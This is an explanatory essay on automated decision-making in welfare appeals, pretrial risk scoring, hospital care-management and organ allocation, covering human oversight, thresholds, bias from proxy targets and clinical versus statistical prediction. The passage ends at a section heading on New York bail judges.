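# Automated decisions in risk assessment and resource allocation, and the loss of human supervision and moral judgement

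## What does it mean to hand a consequential decision to an automated system?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions that people once made themselves. Courts consult software about whom to release before trial, welfare offices use it to find doubtful claims, and insurers, hospitals and banks use it to help choose whom to cover, treat or lend to. These decisions are consequential because they materially change a person's liberty, income, health, housing, work or credit. Organisations adopt the software because it is fast and cheap, and often because they hope it will be more accurate or more even-handed than their staff. Critics worry that nobody properly supervises it. A separate worry, often raised alongside the first, is that nobody any longer asks what would be right in the particular case.

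### One appeal, four arrangements

Suppose a warehouse worker in Nevada loses her job after missing three shifts. The state refuses her unemployment benefit because it holds her at fault, and she appeals. She says her son was in hospital, but her employer says she never called in.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the older procedure, in which a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. The referee decides alone and may be rushed or prejudiced, but the same person has heard the worker, read the file, found the law that applies and signed the result.

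Nevada has since bought a tool from Google for these appeals. The hearing takes place on Zoom, software transcribes it, and the AI compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then drafts a recommended decision for the referee to verify, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). This arrangement is called a *human in the loop* because a person, here the referee, must sign each decision before it takes effect. If the draft goes against the worker but the referee thinks the hospital explains the absences, the referee can depart from the system's output, or *override* it. Staff then revise the document and the agency investigates what happened, according to TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI*.

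Saying that the tool "advises" understates its role, because it writes a complete ruling that lacks only a signature. The agency told The Nevada Independent that the tool can produce a ruling in 5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without it, and that human review adds another 10 to 30 minutes. If those figures hold, the simplest appeals take longer than before, and the time savings come from the hard appeals, where a referee has the most to think about.

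If one rule changed, so that the draft ruling went out after two days unless a referee stopped it, the referee would become a *human on the loop*, someone who watches while the system acts and who may intervene. Silence would then count as agreement, and if the referee were ill that week, the worker would lose her appeal by default. Nevada does not work this way, though some officials elsewhere want something close to it for other tasks. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff and budget cuts. Rojas wants the tools to do the work "and then report back to us". He was talking about agency IT in general, not benefit claims, and he wanted the software to have minimal privileges.

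Finally, there may be no referee at all. The system decides, and the first person to read the ruling may be the worker herself. Speed cameras already work in roughly this way. She could still go to court, but a court acts only when somebody complains, and *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) points out that a Nevada court may not replace the referee's judgement with its own. That deference is sensible when a referee has actually judged the case, but not when the referee has merely signed the ruling, because then nobody has made a judgement for the court to defer to.

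*Delegation* means giving a system all or part of a task of judging or deciding that a person used to do. This is close to the definition of automation in the FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, in which a device independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. On this definition, Nevada has delegated a good deal even though a human signs everything. The formal arrangement is also only a limited guide to how much anyone has handed over in practice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, reserve the word for a stronger kind of reliance, in which someone adopts a machine's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. In their sense, a referee who signs every draft unread is delegating, but one who reads the file first and treats the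 draft as a second opinion is not, even though both have the same formal role.

### Estimating, recommending, allocating

Organisations hand over at least three different tasks. A system may estimate a risk by producing a *risk score*, a number or grade for how likely a stated outcome is for one person. It may recommend an action, such as refusing an appeal. Or it may allocate something scarce, such as a hospital bed, a housing place or an investigator's time.

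The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that combines the first task with the last. It picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for review, and the department stresses that its staff decide what happens to each claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff do make those decisions, but their time is limited, and the model helps determine who bears the burden of a review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors, so roughly four in five of the people reviewed go through an intrusive check that finds none.

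Allocation differs from the other two tasks because each person's result depends on the other claimants. An estimate about the warehouse worker can be right or wrong whatever anyone else's file contains, and if she qualifies for her benefit, the state pays her without reducing her neighbour's cheque. But if there are 100 hearing slots this month and 140 appeals, any rule that moves her into the first hundred moves somebody else out. She can also lose her slot when nothing about her has changed, because a new appellant ranks higher. This is true of any ranking, fair or unfair, because there are fewer slots than claimants. Allocation therefore always requires a decision that estimation can avoid, about whether need, likely benefit, time spent waiting or something else gives one person a better claim than another. More accurate scores do not settle this. The scarce thing is also not always a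 benefit. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that state bodies use machine learning to allocate coercion as well as goods among individuals.

### What supervision consists of

A person assigned to supervise an automated system can do so only if they have authority to change the outcome, information that would reveal a mistake, time to look, competence to understand what they see, and willingness to step in. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw a similar list from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. Their conditions are causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation and about what one could do), self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task, which is hard when the job is dull. They also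 warn of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to make a difference, for example because the stop button is broken or because the workplace disregards what they do by default.

The Nevada referee has the authority, since a draft has no effect until the referee signs it. It is less certain that the referee has the information. The Nevada Independent reports that in trials on old appeals, the tool at times cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, faults that the agency's director says it has fixed. Anyone can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but only someone who already knows the file will notice that a document is missing. A referee who held the hearing may remember a letter from the hospital, while a colleague brought in to sign a backlog of decisions would not. Google's contract required the tool to reach decisions that state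 workers judged correct at least nine times out of ten. If the tool only meets that minimum, the referee's review is the only protection for the one claimant in ten whose draft decision is wrong.

Time and willingness depend on the employer. The US Department of Veterans Affairs says that a trained employee decides every disability claim. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Representative Nikki Budzinski replied at a congressional hearing that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and punished employees who missed production targets. She is an opposition politician making a case, but it is plausible that reviewers will hurry if they are punished for being slow. Nevada's practice of investigating each disagreement might have a similar effect. It should help the agency find faults in the tool, but it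 also means that reviewers set off an inquiry only when they override the tool. Reviewers may lean towards the machine's output even without such pressure, a tendency known as automation bias.

People need to keep the skills to take over when automation fails. The FAA chapter forbids systems that rely so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people could no longer operate safely by hand after a failure. Press accounts of the Nevada arrangements describe no comparable rule.

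### What moral judgement adds to prediction

Suppose the referee has all of this and checks the draft thoroughly. The transcript is accurate, the law is the right one, and earlier referees did usually refuse workers who missed shifts without calling in. The referee must still make a *moral judgement*, which here means deciding what matters in this case and whether the rule should apply to it. *Discretion* is an official's authority to act on such a judgement by departing from a general rule for reasons particular to the case.

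Comparing a case with past rulings can show how referees tend to treat unexplained absence, but not whether a parent at a hospital bedside is the kind of person the rule was meant to catch. Even a perfect forecast of a referee's ruling predicts a person's judgement, so it depends on referees continuing to judge cases.

When a consequential decision is handed to an automated system, what is at stake is individual justice, the idea that officials should assess people individually and not only by rules drawn from similar cases. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this idea to Aristotle, and German jurisprudence calls it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of EU policy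 on human oversight, adds that discretion supplies proportionality and common sense, and that dealing with a human official makes people feel heard. The study treats these as the standard for judging whether oversight is meaningful.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), however, finds that simple decision trees that use a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, much of what looks like individual judgement may be habit, and the warehouse worker's referee might well have refused her by rote. I don't think this shows that discretion is worthless, because a tree can fit most decisions and still fail on the unusual cases that discretion is meant for.

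It does show that the right comparison is with how officials actually judge cases. Binns also warns that if humans look at only some cases, people will receive individual justice unevenly.

### From mortality tables to software agents

Institutions used statistics to judge individuals long before computers existed. Life insurers were pricing policies from mortality tables in the eighteenth century, and American lenders adopted statistical credit scoring in the decades after the Second World War. Both practices treat a person as a member of a group with a known record.

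Government offices then automated whole procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), revised in 2023, describes how computer systems in several countries began issuing many decisions on student loans, benefits, speeding fines and tax returns. It draws on Bovens and Zouridis, who argued in 2002 that responsibility had moved from "street-level bureaucrats", who meet the public, to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn policy into code. Meanwhile, American courts adopted risk scores for sentencing and parole. A 2016 investigation of one such tool found that judges did not fully understand how it calculated its scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

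Some of the welfare systems failed badly. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece hostile to such systems, describes Michigan's MiDAS, which accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud; an audit found that 93 per cent of its flags were wrong. The same piece describes WISeR, a Medicare programme that began in January 2026, uses AI to screen certain services in six states, and pays contractors a share of the savings from denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for information about the programme. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) use the records it obtained to argue for stronger legal limits in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. States facing federal penalties for food-stamp errors are spending millions on untested AI to scan applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting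 on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

Language models changed what the reviewer receives. A credit score is only a number, so someone still has to write the refusal, whereas Nevada's tool drafts the ruling and the reasons for it. Software agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, can also carry out the decision. But newer technology does not always mean more delegation, since a speed camera leaves less to human judgement than Nevada's language model does. Private individuals also ask chatbots about their health or finances. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies of this use measure intentions or rely on self-reports, so nobody yet knows how often people actually hand over the decision.

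### Two losses

Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020), in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, observe that designers can build a system to leave moral control with humans, reduce it, or prevent it. Human supervision is separate from moral control, and either can be lost while the other remains.

Suppose an officer has plenty of time to examine every speed-camera photograph and cancels any fine where the camera misread the number plate. The officer is really supervising the system, but if he has no power to excuse a driver who was rushing a child to hospital, he can't exercise moral judgement in that driver's case. The people who wrote the rules may have exercised it in advance by deciding that no excuse should count, but they did not see this driver and may never have thought of anyone like him.

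Moral judgement can also fail when a conscientious official has full discretion but incomplete information. FedScoop reports that an inspector general found some 8,000 automated decisions or letters from the US veterans' pension service that omitted favourable findings and gave incomplete summaries of the evidence. An examiner relying on such a summary might think hard about what the veteran deserves and be willing to bend a rule for a good reason, but she could not tell that the software had left evidence out. The traffic officer has all the records and needs permission to let someone off, but more discretion would not help this examiner. She needs the original records and the time to read them.

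## How does a score become a decision about a person?

By the time a file reaches the veterans' examiner or the traffic officer, other people have already decided what the software should predict, which records it should learn from and how high a score must be before it leads to action. These decisions are partly moral, and most of the developers, managers and budget officials who make them will never meet the person concerned.

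The process usually has six steps. Someone chooses an outcome to predict, gathers past cases in which the outcome is known, and fits a statistical model to them. The model produces a risk score for each new person. Someone then sets a *threshold*, the score above or below which officials take a different action, or ranks people and fills the available places in that order. The last step is to attach an action to each score or rank. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that building such a system means deciding which factors are irrelevant, where the cut-offs fall, what counts as success and which errors are acceptable. She argues that more data cannot make those decisions neutral.

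### Choosing the outcome and the cases

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool that American courts use when setting the conditions of a defendant's release before trial. Its weights are public, so anyone can follow the calculation from start to finish, unlike that of COMPAS, the proprietary tool at issue in *State v. Loomis*.

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) first chose what to predict. Earlier tools had merged the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime into a single number, and the developers wanted to separate them, according to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The two risks call for different responses. A man who forgets his hearings may only need a text message, but a merged score could give him the same score as someone the court fears will rob a shop. The PSA therefore produces one score for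 failure to appear and another for new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest.

The second score counts arrests because courts have records of them and nobody has a record of undetected crimes. *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the tool, defines a new arrest as any arrest while on pretrial release, including one made by citation or summons. The score therefore counts people arrested by mistake as failures and people who commit crimes without being caught as successes. The same behaviour will also produce more "failures" in districts that the police patrol more heavily. This means the score partly predicts what the police will do, which the developers could hardly have avoided.

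The roughly 750,000 past cases came from about 300 jurisdictions, and researchers then checked the tool on another 500,000 from a different mix of places, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2021). Earlier judges had in effect chosen the sample, because researchers could see the results of release only for defendants those judges had released. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss a hearing or be arrested again on the street.

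The developers fitted the model with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each of several factors is associated with a yes-or-no outcome. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes one of them, Dr Lowenkamp, as saying that the weights came from the resulting odds ratios, with some adjustment to make scoring easier. The final model leaves out housing, employment, mental health and drug use. Some of these might have improved the predictions, but then losing a job or a flat could have raised someone's score. Somebody has to decide whether using a factor is fair, even when statistics show how much accuracy it adds.

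### One defendant, scored by hand

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 21. The police arrest him for stealing a bicycle. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and one missed court date from last year. He has never served a jail sentence and has no record of violence.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) prohibits courts from calculating real scores by hand, because people make mistakes. Calculating Daniel's score by hand takes a minute. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and a dash means the factor doesn't count towards that outcome.

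| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – | Yes |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 | No |
| Current offence is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 | No |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – | Yes |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – | No |
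| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 | Yes |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | None |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – | One |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – | No |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – | No |
| **Daniel's points** | **4** | **7** | **2** | |

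The tool then converts the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. Four points for failure to appear give Daniel a 4, and seven points for new arrest give him a 5. He has fewer than the four points needed for a violence flag, so he doesn't get one.

The pending charge adds more to his new-arrest score than anything else about him, although it has not been proved. If the charge had been dropped the day before he took the bicycle, his score would have been 3 instead of 5. This may be sound as a forecast, since people with an open case may be more likely to be arrested again. A court that presumes him innocent might still hesitate to hold an accusation against him. His age raises a similar difficulty, because he can't control it. He is 21, and at 23 he would have scored 4.

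### The same scores in two places

A court turns Daniel's scores into conditions of release by looking them up in a local grid, the *release conditions matrix*. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises each jurisdiction to draw up its own matrix through a policy team, which usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff. The team decides which level of release goes in each box and what a person at that level must do.

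The sample matrix from the Superior Court and Probation Department of Calaveras County, California, puts Daniel at level 2 of 3, based on his scores of 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest. He would check in by telephone, get reminders of his court dates and perhaps have some conditions specific to his case. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts him at level 4 of 5 for the same scores, with two face-to-face meetings and two phone calls every month. A past jail sentence would have raised his new-arrest score to 6. Calaveras would then have added a monthly office visit, and New Orleans would have recommended a detention hearing.

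So the same man with the same forecast gets light conditions in one place and heavy ones in another, depending on what local officials are willing to risk and what they can afford. The PSA's developers avoided judging how a missed hearing compares with a new arrest by keeping the two scores separate. The policy team has to make that judgement whenever it fills in a box in the grid, because each box combines the two scores.

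Some places also let certain facts override the grid. In the Arizona Courts framework, a violence flag or any of the listed serious charges leads directly to a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge releases the defendant. A person with no criminal record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low on the PSA, and few officials would want to release that person with only a text reminder. But the guide warns that too many exceptions would undermine the rule. The organisation's *Responsible Use of the PSA* also holds that no matrix should include a recommendation of detention, because jailing someone before trial first requires robust due process.

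Attaching an action to a score also assumes that the action will help, which has to be tested separately. The guide reports that court-date reminders can improve appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. It also reports that studies have generally failed to find that monitoring reduces arrests, and that people with a low risk of failure did no better under it, and sometimes worse. A county that gives more monitoring to people with high new-arrest scores may therefore be imposing a burden that prevents very little. Daniel's score of 5 estimates what will happen to him, but it doesn't show whether a fortnightly meeting would change that.

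### Where the threshold comes from

Sometimes the choice is simpler, and a court only has to decide whether to detain or release someone. The right threshold then depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will do serious harm if released. Let c_FP be the cost of detaining someone who would have done no harm (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of releasing someone who then does harm (a false negative). If the court detains the defendant, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP. If it releases him, the expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

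(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN.

Adding *p* × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < *p* × (c_FP + c_FN), and therefore

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrongful release counts as four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold for detention is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the two count equally, it is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A defendant whose probability is 0.3 is therefore detained under the first weighting but released under the second. The forecast and the facts about him are the same in both cases, and more research into his background would not resolve the disagreement unless it changed the 0.3.

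The same rule can be used to work out the ratio implied by a threshold. A court that detains everyone who scores above 0.1 is acting as though a wrongful release were nine times as bad as a wrongful detention, even if no one at the court has said so. Working out this ratio is useful for any threshold, because officials often find it easier to defend a number like 0.1 than the ratio behind it.

The derivation treats a correct decision as harmless, but a defendant who would have done harm still loses his job and his liberty when the court detains him. If detention counts as a loss of 1 whether or not the forecast was right, and harm after release still counts as a loss of 4, the court should detain only when 4*p* exceeds 1, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25. The rule also assumes that the probability is accurate and that detention prevents the harm.

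The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Susienka gives the example of a bank that cares less about judging applicants correctly than about avoiding bad loans, and so turns away some people who would have repaid. With invented figures, suppose the bank earns £1,000 on a good loan and loses £9,000 on a default. It should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1,000/10,000, or 10 per cent. Suppose also that a wrongly refused applicant loses £2,000, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. If the bank counted her loss as well as its own, the threshold would rise to 3,000/12,000, or 25 per cent. The bank refuses applicants between 10 and 25 per cent because it leaves their losses out of the calculation. This is not dishonest, and a private lender may be entitled to do it, but a welfare office that set its threshold in the same way would be harder to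 defend.

### Fifty places for a thousand people

When the number of places is fixed, nobody needs to choose a threshold. Suppose a city has 1,000 people at risk of eviction and money to help 50 of them. It scores everyone and helps the 50 people with the highest scores. If the lowest score among those 50 is 0.62, then 0.62 is the cut-off, and a person who scores 0.61 gets no help.

If the council halved the budget next year, the cut-off might rise to 0.74, even though nobody had changed their view of how bad eviction is. The official who set the budget would have moved the threshold, probably without thinking of it as a threshold. If a recession doubled everyone's risk, the city would still help exactly 50 people. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model whose probabilities were all twice as high as they should be would pick the same people as an accurate one.

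Budgets affect pretrial release too. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance tells counties to count how many defendants fall into each box of their matrix, because that determines how much supervision the counties must provide. A county with only two pretrial officers might instead start from its staffing and draw the boxes so that few defendants fall into those requiring the most supervision.

Aid programmes also rank people for a fixed number of places. Novissi, in Togo, ranked households from mobile-phone data to reach the poorest 29 per cent. In its rural evaluation, 47 per cent of the households it selected were eligible, and it selected 47 per cent of the eligible households, according to Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*. The two figures match because there were as many places as eligible households, so each ineligible household selected took the place of an eligible one.

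The people at highest risk are not always the ones whom help would benefit most. Suppose one tenant has a 90 per cent chance of eviction, which a caseworker could lower to 85, and another has a 50 per cent chance, which the same caseworker could lower to 20. Ranking by risk puts the first tenant ahead, although the caseworker could do more for the second. One might still prefer to help the person in greater danger, but that is an ethical position and needs an argument. Often nobody makes one, because past records show who was evicted but not what a caseworker would have achieved.

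### When cost stood in for need

The best-known failure of this kind came from American hospitals, which use commercial software to pick patients for "care management" programmes. These programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and target of one such system in real use, data that outside researchers rarely get.

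The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

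By that standard it was fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so a given score meant nearly the same spending for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same scores.

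This happened because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, as well as to mistrust and discrimination in the health system. A patient who can't get to a specialist doesn't generally get a specialist's bill. The software correctly predicted that her care would be cheap, and the hospital took this as a sign that she needed less help.

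To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those whom the hospital would have identified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That second figure measures the gap, but no forecasting tool could be expected to reach it, since the simulation used patients' actual health. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its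 highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, against 16.5 per cent for the total-cost model, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money could still have had a reason to prefer predicting cost. All three targets would have seemed reasonable, but choosing chronic conditions over total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group most likely to get help.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same model-building process and kinds of data, and still left race out.

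The figures in this case date from the last decade and do not describe the software that hospitals use in 2026. By the time the article appeared, the manufacturer had accepted the finding and begun working with the researchers, who were unpaid, to build the change into a later version. The 84 per cent figure comes from a first trial of the new target, before any updated version was released, so it can't show how much patients eventually gained.

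### Who should get the liver

British transplant doctors have tried to rank patients directly by benefit. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list for a liver in the UK, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*. Since 2018 the health service has offered most livers from dead donors through a national scheme based on a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the patient's estimated survival time with the transplant minus their estimated survival time on the waiting list without it, with each estimate produced by a separate statistical model.

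A score that combines urgency with expected survival after a transplant fits the purpose of a transplant better than either measure alone. Ranking only by urgency might give livers to people who would die soon even with one, and ranking only by survival afterwards would favour patients healthy enough to wait. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the list. The charity British Liver Trust explains that a patient's score changes with every liver because it depends on the donor as well as the patient. The patient with the highest score for a liver gets the offer, if the doctors think the organ is suitable.

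Critics object that the score works against younger patients. Much of their objection is that it counts survival only over five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and forty with one. She would gain 37 years, but because the count stops at five, her score is 5 − 3 = 2. A 65-year-old who would live one year without a transplant and eight with one would gain only seven years, but his score is 5 − 1 = 4, so he gets the liver. Younger patients often survive longer on the waiting list, so they can be disadvantaged in this way each time a liver arrives.

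One reason to stop at five years is that forecasts over decades are much less reliable. Another is that a patient with three years left may still receive a later offer, while one with a few months may not. Counting every future year would also push older patients down the list simply because they have fewer years left to gain. The five-year limit is a technical detail, but it settles how much a young person's longer future should count, a question on which thoughtful people disagree. Changing the limit would change who gets a liver even if every survival estimate were perfect.

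NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. According to its *Medical Director Bulletin*, a committee has since completed a review of the scheme, and the work has moved on to implementation. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, lists no changes to the score. The only two changes it lists are to the number of livers a centre may accept at once and to the criteria for splitting a liver between two patients.

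There was a similar dispute about age in heart allocation, over a plain rule of priority. In December 2026 the same body announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had previously come behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and doctors and families had protested that children waited five times as long. Doctors and families could protest effectively because the rule was written down and they could see its effects.

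### When a language model writes the assessment

Suppose a court gave Daniel's file to a language model and asked it to assess his risk and recommend conditions. The model might write two sensible paragraphs that mention his pending charge and missed hearing, call him a moderate risk and suggest monthly meetings. A judge could find this easier to read than a row of points. The recommendation would still imply some weighting of the pending charge against the misdemeanour, and of a wrongful release against a wrongful detention. But no table would show that the pending charge counted three times as much as the misdemeanour, and no document would record anyone's decision about how the two errors compare.

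None of the model's billions of numbers is the weight on a pending charge. The reasons in its two paragraphs can't substitute for that weight, because the same model wrote them and they may not show what decided the result. Daniel's lawyer could object to the three points in the published table, and a policy team could vote to move him to another box in the grid, but with the written assessment neither would know what to ask for.

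A court could test the model by changing Daniel's age to 23, deleting the pending charge, and running the file a few hundred times to see how often the recommendation changes. This would give the court a fair idea of how the model treats young men who steal bicycles, but little idea of how it treats a mother of four who faces a fraud charge. The court would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated the model.

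It is also hard to say whose values the assessment would reflect. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Drawing on earlier research, Nowak warns that when those people's priorities differ for reasons the model can't observe, training blends the priorities and can produce a rule that none of them holds. In Daniel's case, the model might weigh a missed hearing in a way that officials in both Calaveras and New Orleans would reject.

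A county could limit the model to finding facts in the file, such as the date of the missed hearing, and use the published table for scoring. Alternatively, it could let the model write the whole assessment and instruct it to weigh a wrongful release four times as heavily as a wrongful detention. The ratio would then appear in the instructions, but a judge reading the two paragraphs about Daniel could not tell whether the model had applied it.

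## Do the systems decide better than the specialists they replace?

A judge who distrusted the written assessment of Daniel could set it aside and rely on her own experience. Researchers have been testing since the 1920s whether doing so serves people like him, or the public, better.

### Specialists against formulas

In that decade the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to find out which prisoners returned to crime after release. He drew up 21 factors, including age, type of offence and previous employment, and gave each man one point for every favourable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how Burgess compared this method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men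 who had come before the board.

| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The count matched or beat both psychiatrists, even though it gave a prediction for every man and they could also answer "uncertain". The psychiatrists also differed a good deal from each other, so a prisoner's prospects could depend on which of them saw him.

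In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist or a formula predicts better when both have the same information about a person and only a few outcomes are possible. He used "clinical judgement" to mean whatever goes on in the specialist's head, and "statistical prediction" to mean applying a fixed rule based on how often each outcome occurred in the past. In the studies he found, the rule was seldom worse and often much better.

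Later reviews supported his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 predictions from studies of human health and behaviour, and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. According to Recht, the formula won by at least about five percentage points in 46 per cent of the predictions, the two were roughly level in 48 per cent, and the specialists did substantially better in fewer than 6 per cent. A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues favoured statistics in 52 per cent of 48 predictions and clinicians in 10 per cent. The ties also support delegation, because a formula that only matches a psychiatrist's accuracy costs far less to run.

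Many clinicians found this hard to accept. The psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because what he does depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill took the opposite view in medicine, writing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor could learn nothing from earlier patients. Hill's point is hard to dispute, since a specialist who appeals to experience is also comparing the case with others, from memory.

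### Why averages favour the formula

Recht explains the formula's success with a short argument from decision theory. Take everyone who has the same recorded facts, and let *q* be the share of them who reoffend. A forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where reoffending counts as 1 and staying out of trouble as 0. The average penalty for the group is

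*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast for each person is therefore the group's rate, which an actuarial table estimates.

Treating people in the group differently, without further information about them, only lowers accuracy. If three in ten of these men reoffend, a rule that predicts "no" for all of them is right 70 per cent of the time. A psychiatrist who has the same facts, but whose mood or memory leads him to say "yes" to a random three in ten, predicts the correct number of reoffenders but is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

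A specialist can beat a well-made table by knowing something the table leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. The table still gives 90 per cent, although anyone who knows about the leg would expect a much lower chance. Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they were right. When a specialist departs from the table on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of the two is correct. If she departs from it 20 times and is right 9 times, the table was right the other 11 times, so her exceptions have made the predictions worse, however sensible each one sounded.

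Recht accepts all this evidence but argues that judging forecasters by their average score makes a statistical method the best one almost by definition, which he calls "metrical determinism". Meehl's result therefore applies to questions with a short list of possible answers and a later event that shows who was right. Parole fits reasonably well, but the Nevada worker's appeal does not, because no later event will show whether a mother at a hospital bedside deserved to be excused. Google's contract in Nevada measured the tool by whether state workers judged its decisions correct, so that measure could not show whether the tool decided better than the workers.

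### New York's bail judges

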